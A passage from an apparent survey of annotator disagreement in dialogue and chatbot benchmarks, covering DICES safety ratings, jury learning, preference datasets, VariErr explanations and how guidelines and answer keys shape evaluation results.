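X scores higher than Y on average but lower for the worse-served group. The average depends on the size of the groups, so if 80% of users belonged to group A, X would score 0.80 and Y 0.54. Scoring by the worse-served group removes that dependence but ranks the coin toss above both X and Y, although hardly anyone would want an assistant to handle bookings that way. The adaptive system is clearly the best of the four, though it has to find out which group a user belongs to. If half its users came from each group, it would score only 0.5 against a single gold label, so separate keys are needed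 to show its advantage.

### Variation as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make the most ambitious case for preserving differences. They argue that researchers first treated human label variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. On this view, a dataset should preserve people's differing values even when this doesn't make a model more accurate. They discuss preference datasets, in which people compare or rate a chatbot's possible replies and developers use the results to train it, but the same judgments can also serve as an answer key.

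Xu and colleagues compare building such a dataset to running a survey. Designers should define the population they want to represent, set quotas for groups within it, and recruit through several channels to reach people whom a single platform would miss. If some groups are still too small, designers can give their answers more weight. Reweighting can change an answer key considerably. If group A makes up 80% of the population, the reweighted soft label for the dinner item is 84% "leave off," 12% "ask again" and 4% "add." If group A makes up only 20%, the shares are 36%, 48% and 16%, and "ask again" becomes the most common answer. The original soft label put "leave off" at 60% because the designers recruited five people from each group.

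Xu and colleagues also want designers to release each annotator's answers. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, originally included only average scores and later added the individual ones. According to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and another dataset, and annotation error alone explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. For decisions that must have a single outcome, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which rule by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions beside the ruling.

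One measure they propose, *minority regret*, is how much worse a group fares than it would under a system built for it. Group B's regret is 1.0 under System X and 0.7 under System Y. They concede that this approach requires more money and computing power. Their central claim is a value judgment, so no experiment could refute it, but it does not settle which differences to preserve. A designer with a limited budget still has to know which people are likely to answer differently.

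### DICES: many annotators for each conversation

The best-known attempt to compare how different groups judge chatbot replies is DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. People deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply in conversations of at most five turns, and annotators read each conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. Most annotation projects use three to five annotators per conversation, which is too few to compare groups, so DICES used far more.

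| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators | 173, in the United States and India | 123, in the United States |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 (104 after screening) |
| Safety criteria | 24 | 16 |

For the smaller set, the team aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Every annotator rated every conversation, so differences between groups cannot come from one group seeing worse conversations. The team then removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 57 were women and 47 were men. By race or ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

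The safety questions asked whether the reply contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation or violations of other content policies, such as endorsing a product. Annotators answered each question yes, no or unsure. A single yes made the person's overall rating "unsafe," and if there was no yes, a single unsure made it "unsure." Under this strict rule, an annotator with a 1% chance of mistakenly answering yes on each of the 16 criteria would rate about 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe." About 60% of ratings were "safe," 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure."

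*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this data. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. The pooled figure of 59% doesn't show this difference, and a designer who had recruited only White annotators might well have stored "safe" as the expected answer.

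The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it does not establish a general pattern. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern across all 350 conversations. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the members of each group agreed with one another, and a similar measure for how much they agreed with everyone outside the group. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio above 1 for a group with a shared outlook of its own. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and counted how often the random groups produced a more extreme value.

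Neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Among racial and ethnic groups, only Latine annotators had a significant ratio (1.14). Larger differences appeared for combinations of race and gender.

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
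| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with one another partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe," compared with about twice as often among all annotators. Asian women agreed with one another less than they agreed with everyone else, so a separate answer key for them would not represent a shared view.

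These results only partly support perspectivism. Some groups had just nine members, and only the ratio for White men remained significant after Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Even the most cohesive group had an alpha of only 0.24. Storing one gold label per group would therefore have the same problem, on a smaller scale, that perspectivists see in storing one for everybody.

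Homan and colleagues analyzed both DICES sets together with a statistical model that separates the effects of the annotator, the conversation and the annotator's background. They found that race and gender mattered more in combination than separately. A version of the model given only the identities of the annotator and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The small increase suggests that once a designer knows how a particular person tends to answer, knowing that person's demographic group adds little information. Background may still matter, because each person's typical rating already reflects any effect it has.

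### Different readings of the same witness

The relevant groups may not be demographic. In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) studied questions from members of the US Congress and witnesses' replies at hearings. They took the first 50 exchanges from each of 20 hearings and paid up to seven Mechanical Turk workers to interpret each exchange. Workers first said whether the witness answered the question, shifted to something else or could not answer, and then judged the witness's intent. A shift, for example, could be an honest correction of the question or a dodge, and a witness who could not answer might be honest or lying.

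The workers disagreed on 53.5% of the exchanges. In one, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, began his reply by saying it might be useful to clarify what actually happened. A worker who viewed him positively thought he was correcting the question, while one who viewed him negatively thought he was dodging it. Workers agreed much more about what kind of reply the witness gave (alpha of 0.65) than about intent (0.38), which suggests they understood the categories and differed mainly over whether to trust the speaker.

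Ferracane and colleagues then trained a language model to predict, for each reply, every label that at least two workers had chosen. Including the workers' feelings about the witness in the model's input raised its macro-F1, an average score across the six labels, from 57.6 to 60.5. The score for "lying" rose from 42.6 to 54.4. Adding the text of the question slightly lowered the overall score.

The gain is statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. Workers rated their feelings after reading each batch of five exchanges, and 59% of those who completed more than one batch changed their rating. One explained, "When he said that, I got a different attitude towards him." An evasive reply could therefore have caused the dislike that the model used to predict the label "dodge." Workers who felt the same way about a witness also agreed only slightly more than workers in general, so feelings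 explained only part of the disagreement. Still, a designer who had recorded only age, race and gender would have missed this influence.

### Choosing whose answers count

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose a way to use separate answers when a system must make one decision. They think that whoever builds a classifier should state openly whose judgment it follows. The designer fills a jury, by default of 12 people, by specifying how many seats go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system then works in four steps:

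1. A model learns from past annotations to predict how each annotator would rate a new item.
2. The system draws many juries at random, all with the makeup the designer specified.
3. It predicts each juror's answer and combines them within each jury, by majority vote for categories or by an average for ratings.
4. It reports the median verdict across the juries, along with how often the juries differed.

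The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. For the dinner item, a jury with six people from each group would typically leave the user off. "Ask again" would usually become the most common answer only if at least nine jurors came from group B. A designer can use this to judge how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on the toxicity of social media comments. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of those juries. They had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many nonbinary members as juries drawn from the dataset's annotators would have had. Using the moderators' juries instead of a standard classifier changed the decision on 14% of comments.

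Those changes are not necessarily improvements, since the study had no independent standard of toxicity. The jurors' answers are also predictions of what real annotators would say about a comment they never read. For a benchmark, it would be safer to collect real answers from the chosen groups and use predicted ones only to explore how much the choice of groups matters. Jury learning does make the designer's choice of groups visible, whereas in a majority vote the mix depends on who signed up for the work.

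### Asking the public how assistants should respond

Recent projects have asked larger and more varied groups what assistants should say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

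Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with the model were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result and released the data. However, the project concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them to future research. A perspectivist would want to know whether everyone agreed with the model 80% of the time, or whether, for example, nine-tenths of people agreed 85% of the time and the rest only 35%. OpenAI suggests that later work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

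In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Some sets of replies contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned toward each side of both contrasts, so a person's country would be a poor guide to the reply they wanted.

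The replies of 21 language models varied much less. In English they leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The models date from 2025, but the finding points to a general problem with collecting preferences. Some people prefer a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" that draws on religious faith, and others prefer a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, no choice of annotators will reveal that difference. Sets of four replies generated in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

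Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, so researchers can also study how consistent individual annotators are. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 participants, had one annotator per prompt and a median of six conversations per person.

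Some shared prompts may not bring out people's values clearly. For this reason, *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset of values in several countries, excludes the prompts that Zhang's team wrote in advance from its comparison with Community Alignment. Prompts that participants write themselves are more likely to concern things they care about, but an answer key for comparing groups cannot rely on them alone, because everyone must answer the same items.

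### How much group membership explains

Demographic groups differ in their average ratings. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analyzes 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, on a five-point scale. Black annotators gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than White annotators, after controlling for the comment. Annotators aged 25 to 39 gave lower ratings than the youngest group, while women and men did not differ significantly. These differences are modest and are of little use for predicting how any one person will rate a comment.

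Predicting individual answers is a harder test. In their work on jury learning, Gordon and colleagues compared models that predicted each annotator's toxicity rating on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding annotators' demographic and other group characteristics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which uses the same data, found that demographics improved predictions by 10%. Annotators' survey answers helped about as much, and combining them with demographics worked best. In that model, however, adding identities to demographics did not help, so the benefit of identities depends on how a model uses them.

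The most thorough test gives less support for using demographics to predict ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including DICES-350, with a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

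When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each person's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was using the traits to identify individuals and had learned little about groups.

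Llama 3 8B is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find patterns that it missed. But the result fits the Opt-ICL findings from the 2025 disagreement competition, where an annotator's earlier answers helped greatly and demographics hardly helped at all.

These findings do not contradict the average differences between groups. On the lynching conversation, guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White annotators would be right for 25, while guessing it only for the Black annotators would be right for 32. Knowing an annotator's race improves the guess, but it is still wrong for one person in three, even on a conversation chosen for its large racial gap. Treating a group's average as the view of each member is called the *ecological fallacy*. Benchmark designers can reasonably use demographic groups to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others, but they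 have much less reason to assume that a particular user wants what most of their group wants.

### Deciding which groups count

Each added characteristic divides the annotators into smaller groups. Two genders, five racial or ethnic categories and three age bands make 30 groups, so the 104 annotators in DICES-350 would average three or four per group. Estimates for groups this small are very imprecise. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous annotators and estimated that those with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to find a conversation unsafe. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with either no difference or a very large one.

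Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a varied pool of annotators, measuring which characteristics go with shared views, and recruiting by those characteristics for the rest of the project. Designers would have to repeat this for each task, because the relevant characteristics vary. In the team's own results, the combination of race and gender mattered most for chatbot safety in the United States, while age and region mattered more in a second dataset, where 4,309 people from 21 countries rated offensive posts. The method can also test only the characteristics that a project records. Aroyo and colleagues kept the number of categories small to make recruitment and analysis manageable, and acknowledge that finer ones might reveal more.

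The recorded characteristics may be wrong too. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that some annotators in the toxicity data gave different ages or other details on different occasions, and it uses the answer each person gave most often. Screening annotators can also change the balance between groups. In DICES-350, it removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have worked less carefully, but a designer who wants to represent particular groups should check whom the screening excludes.

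For the dinner booking, the designer could ask each worker whether an assistant should act on a hint or wait for a clear answer, and group workers by their replies. This would probably be more useful than grouping them by any demographic category, but only if workers applied the same principle to most items, which the designer could check.

Keeping answers separate by person avoids having to choose groups, but it requires many answers from each person and doesn't help with a new user. Separate answers also affect the result only if the system is given the identity of the person whose answer it should match, or if the designer looks for people whose answers it misses on item after item. Averaging a system's scores across all ten workers gives its rate of agreement with a randomly chosen worker, so X still beats Y. Scoring each system by its worst-served worker is no better, because X scores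 0 for four of the ten workers and any other fixed action also scores 0 for somebody.

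## What causes annotators to disagree

The six-three-one split over the dinner booking could have several causes. If some workers answered carelessly, the designer should remove their mistakes. If the instructions didn't specify whether an assistant should act on a hint, the designer should rewrite them. If careful workers interpreted the remark differently, the answer key should probably keep their answers.

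Researchers can't distinguish these situations from a low agreement score alone, and high agreement is no easier to interpret. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, points out that agreement can rise because annotators have become less arbitrary or because meaningful differences between them have disappeared. Researchers therefore need other evidence, which they can get by repeating questions, asking annotators for their reasons or changing the task.

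### Asking the same person again

Only asking the same workers again can show whether they disagree because they are unsure or because they hold different settled views, since inter-annotator agreement can be identical in both cases. Suppose a large crowd answers the dinner item today and again in a month, and each time 60% leave the user off, 30% ask again and 10% add the user. Two different workers then agree 46% of the time, as often as System Y matched a random worker. If everyone is unsure and picks at random with those probabilities, each worker also repeats their own earlier answer 46% of the time. If everyone has a settled view, nearly all of them repeat their answer.

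Few annotation projects ask the same person the same question twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Alpha isn't directly comparable with the repeat ratings, and one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale. But random answers would have produced many larger differences, so most of these annotators probably had fairly stable standards that differed from one another's.

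Repeating a question measures whether a worker is consistent, not whether they are right. A worker can be consistent by always clicking the first option or by misunderstanding the same idiom every time. A worker who changes their answer may have been careless, or may have found the remark equally open to either answer both times.

### Asking for reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate error from interpretation. Four annotators, the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they read all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names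 removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, four annotators read that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two said the text left this open because it gives only a lower limit. A third thought the text implied that they could, but later rejected that explanation, as did everyone else. The fourth saw a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. This annotator also later rejected their own explanation, although two of the others found it reasonable. Whether "contradiction" was a mistake therefore depends on whether it is judged by the annotator who chose it or by the others.

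| | Before the second round | Accepted by the person who wrote it | Accepted by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

If annotators agreed completely on a single label for each item, the average would be 1 label per item. The excess over 1 fell by about a third when annotators reviewed their own work, and by nearly two-thirds when their colleagues' judgments were applied. Much of the apparent variation was therefore error even by the more lenient test, but some remained under the stricter one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report errors on 188 items, or 37.6%. Only 129 labels met their definition of an error, so 188 is presumably the number of items on which an annotator rejected at least one of their own explanations.

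Rare answers were more likely to be wrong, but most were still valid. Of the 100 labels in the new dataset that ChaosNLI's crowd workers had chosen least often, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Deleting the rarest answers would therefore remove nearly two valid labels for every error.

These proportions don't carry over to crowdsourced dialogue, because the annotators were trained and the items came from a set selected for disagreement among earlier annotators. In the second round, annotators had also just read three colleagues' explanations, so some may have rejected their own because they had learned something since the first round. Annotators who stick to a misreading will also still judge it valid.

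Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same judgments to estimate where disagreement comes from. In their model, an answer depends on how hard the item is, the annotator's lasting habits, passing conditions such as tiredness, and how the annotator understands that particular item. The balance among these sources depended on how an error was defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items differed more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant rejecting one's own explanation, items hardly differed (0.05) and annotators differed greatly (1.19).

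Some annotators also accepted certain colleagues' explanations more readily than others', even after the model accounted for how strict each person was. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. They call this evidence rather than proof, because people who use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines would produce the same pattern. Annotators also differed in how they rejected their own work, which is even harder to interpret. Some may have been careless in the first round or more self-critical in the second, and four people are too few to tell.

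Written reasons can also be unreliable, because people can decide by instinct and invent a justification afterward. Asking for the reason at the moment of labeling helps, but doesn't rule this out. Reasons that someone else infers are probably less reliable. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared the causes of disagreement found in annotators' own explanations with those that linguists had earlier inferred for the same kind of data. The two sets matched poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label for different reasons, so agreement on a label can also hide different interpretations.

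*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators in that collection could choose more than one label but chose only one in 83% of responses. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people who each gave a definite answer. This is some evidence that annotators are not all equally unsure, although they may also pick a single label out of habit.

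### Why people prefer different chatbot replies

Preference datasets are closer to dialogue benchmarks than sentence-pair datasets are. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' judgments in two of them: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The paper's summary figure of "over 30%" is right for the two datasets together but too high for HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

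The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The most common causes were as follows.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
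| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Annotators might disagree about which reply is more helpful when the replies differ greatly in length. For example, when someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply takes 356 words and the other 53. Annotators might also disagree when a prompt can be read in several ways. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply describes the database program in the first person, while the other imitates its command line.

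The last row of the table covers false statements and other faults in the chatbots' replies, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. It doesn't measure how often annotators misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, and the taxonomy has no category for such slips. Xu and colleagues cited this study for their figure of under a quarter for annotation error, but it doesn't support that figure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not annotator errors, which goes further than their method allows.

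The researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, without asking the annotators. Because two chatbot replies nearly always differ in length or format, a reader looking for an explanation would probably have found one even if an annotator had clicked at random. The three researchers who coded the causes also agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The study shows that most of these disagreements have a plausible explanation other than carelessness, but it does not establish how many of the explanations are true.

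The cause still matters for scoring, because a benchmark can favor one side of a reasonable disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which prompts are divisive, then looked at the 50 it ranked highest in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores replies to real user requests. In six cases, the prompt was unclear and one of the systems asked the user what they meant. The judge marked that system as the loser in five of those cases. The sample is tiny and the judge dates from 2024, but a benchmark that worked this way would penalize the dinner assistant for asking again.

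### Changing what annotators see and read

Experiments that vary the task while keeping the replies the same give better evidence of causes. In *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 replies from conversations in which one person recommended movies to another. Three workers judged each reply, seeing none, part or all of the preceding conversation. They rated whether the recommendation was relevant to the request and, in a separate task, how useful the reply was. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message.

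| Conversation shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, plus the user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers agreed more on relevance when they saw more of the conversation, probably because users usually said early on what they wanted. Workers without that context tended to assume the reply was relevant. More context did not have the same effect on usefulness. For example, a user might say they would watch a movie they had earlier claimed to have seen. Only workers with the whole conversation would notice the conflict, and they then had to decide which statement to believe.

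Workers who saw no earlier conversation agreed with one another about usefulness slightly more than those who saw all of it, but the labels from the two conditions matched on only about 15% of replies. Choosing at random among three equally common labels would produce matches about a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have changed the answers systematically. People who have seen very little of a conversation may agree only because they make the same guess.

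Siro and colleagues call their study exploratory, and with only 40 replies, the smaller differences in kappa could be due to chance. They also had no ratings from the original users, so they can't tell which amount of context produced the right labels. The last row of the table suggests that a single sentence stating what the user wanted could replace the full conversation. It worked at least as well, though this may be because users in these dialogues rarely changed their minds.

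The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) wanted human ratings to train ADEM, an early model for scoring dialogue replies. In a pilot, 18 workers rated the same 40 replies. They barely agreed on how specific each reply was to its context (kappa of 0.12). The researchers suspected that specificity was too difficult a concept, so in another trial they asked how common the reply was, and kappa rose to 0.31. They also replaced a question about how much background knowledge the context required (kappa of 0.05) with a yes/no question about whether the context made sense. On the new question, pairs of workers tended to agree either almost perfectly or hardly at all.

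The second trial shows that the question was at least partly responsible for the low agreement of 0.12, which might otherwise have been blamed on the workers or on specificity being subjective. It doesn't show which change helped, because Lowe and colleagues rewrote the description and added clearer examples at the same time. They may also have changed what they were measuring, since an unusual reply is not always specific to its context. They kept only the rating of overall quality, on which workers agreed well. That was reasonable for a training set, but it means that they defined a good reply partly by what workers could agree on.

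### Guidelines that produce local agreement

Researchers who write guidelines together can agree with each other and still disagree with other people. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, compare this to countries whose courts each follow their own precedents and so develop different laws. Six pairs of researchers received the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities in a chatbot's reply: how appropriate it is, how much information it conveys, and how humanlike it is. Each pair rated replies on a five-point scale, discussed their differences and wrote guidelines for others.

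Two pairs repeatedly rated and discussed each set of 50 replies until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. This suggests that the first two pairs agreed more partly because they had already discussed the same replies. Their agreement also fell when they moved on to a new set.

The guidelines diverged most on information and humanlikeness. One pair judged information by how specific the reply was, and another by its length and factual accuracy. For humanlikeness, some pairs told annotators to ignore the earlier conversation, so a reply that copied a previous line word for word could score highly. Other pairs gave such a reply a low score.

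Mechanical Turk workers then used the guidelines to rate 400 replies. The table shows how much workers agreed when they had the same guidelines and when they had guidelines from different pairs.

| Guidelines | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pair 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pair 1's against pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Pairs 3–6, average with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
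| Pairs 3–6, average with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers with different guidelines agreed much less about humanlikeness than workers with the same guidelines, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The guidelines made little difference to agreement about appropriateness among pairs 3 to 6, probably because all the pairs had understood the word in much the same way. Benchmarks that measure appropriateness may therefore depend less on who wrote their guidelines than benchmarks that measure humanlikeness.

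The workers also agreed much less than the researchers had. Pair 1's agreement averaged 0.7, but workers using its guidelines agreed on information barely more than chance would predict. The guidelines may not explain all of the difference between groups of workers, because Lee and colleagues had kept only workers whose pilot ratings agreed well with the researchers'. Each pair may therefore have selected workers who already shared its outlook. Assigning workers to guidelines at random, as Röttger and colleagues did with hate speech, and screening them all in the same way would avoid this.

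### How instructions shape written replies

Instructions influence people who write replies as well as those who rate them. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) studied CCPE-M, a collection of conversations in which a trained person plays a digital assistant and asks users about their taste in movies. Of the 324 words in the assistants' guidelines, 20 were forms of "like." The assistants used the word in their opening turn in 72% of conversations. When they did, 58% of users also used it in their first reply.

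"Like" is an ordinary word for talking about movies, so the users might have chosen it anyway. To test this, Hansen and Søgaard had crowd workers imagine being asked what movies they "like," "love" or "prefer" and write an answer. They collected 120 answers, 40 for each verb. Workers were more likely to use a verb when it appeared in the question. Because only the verb changed, this is good evidence that the wording caused the difference.

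In a benchmark that compares systems' replies with reference responses, this kind of influence creates false agreement. If five workers repeat a word from their instructions, it may look like the natural way to reply, and a system that expresses the same thought differently loses marks. However, changing the verb does not always matter much. Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize movie preferences in CCPE-M. Replacing "like" with "love" in the test sentences lowered its F1 by only 0.3 points, from 79.1 to 78.8. Replacing "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", a phrase few people would use, lowered F1 by 5.3 points.

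The order of the instructions can also affect a conversation, though the effect seems limited. In Taskmaster-1, people booked movie tickets with one of two sets of instructions. When the instructions listed the movie before the city, 75% of conversations mentioned them in that order, compared with 57% when they listed the city first. But the movie came before the theater in 86% to 88% of conversations under both sets, even though one set listed the theater first. People seem to have followed the order in the instructions only where either order felt natural.

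### Finding the cause in a particular benchmark

None of this research gives a general figure for how much disagreement comes from carelessness, and there probably isn't one, because the proportion depends on who answers, what they see and what the designer asks. Designers can investigate their own benchmark by examining a sample of disputed items. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgments and having the same annotators label the same items, so that designers can separate the effects of annotators from those of items.

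A practical version would randomly assign each worker to one of at least two sets of guidelines. Workers would tick every option they find acceptable and give a one-sentence reason. Forcing them to choose one option can make people who accept the same answers appear to disagree. A month later, they would answer again before seeing anyone's reasons, so that the reasons don't influence their second answers. They would then judge all the reasons, including their own.

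This takes too long to do for a whole benchmark. The VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four of them combined, while Circa's five interpretations took about two minutes per exchange. At the VariErr rate, 100 items with four annotators for each of two guidelines would take about 66 hours, plus the time for the repeated answers. That seems reasonable for a benchmark that many researchers will use, and far less work than collecting tens of thousands of answers to a badly worded question.

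For the dinner booking, a looser set of guidelines might tell workers to act on what the user most likely means, and a stricter set might tell them to change a booking only after a clear yes or no. If workers change their answers from one month to the next under the same guidelines, the original split is weak evidence of lasting differences between them. If their answers are stable but most of them ask again under the stricter guidelines and leave the user off under the looser ones, they disagreed about the assistant's job, and the designer can settle that with a policy. But some workers may still ask again under the looser guidelines and explain that an early start doesn't rule out dinner, which means they disagree with the others about what the remark means.

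## How the answer key and the number of annotators change results

Even if annotators have good reasons for disagreeing, a designer may doubt that recording every answer is worth the money. Doing so is easiest to justify if it changes which system scores higher. It does in the dinner-booking example, where System X wins under a gold label and System Y wins under a soft label. But both systems are invented, and most benchmarks also contain many items on which nearly everyone agrees. Some evidence suggests that real rankings can change too. Visual Dialog's two scores can conflict, and Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice ratings can select the wrong LLM judge.

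### Scoring real systems against different keys

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) scored models separately on questions that people agree about and questions that they dispute. They tested content moderation, not dialogue, using 300 TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany, all of which the platform had removed. Annotators answered five yes/no questions about each post. They mostly agreed on whether it was political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was mainly meant to entertain (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

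The researchers ran six models five times each. On the two agreed questions, they compared each model's most common answer with the annotators' majority answer and reported F1. On the three disputed questions, they used the *Brier score*, which depends on the squared difference between the share of runs in which the model said yes and the share of annotators who said yes. Lower scores are better.

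| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Entertainment (Brier) | Reflection (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
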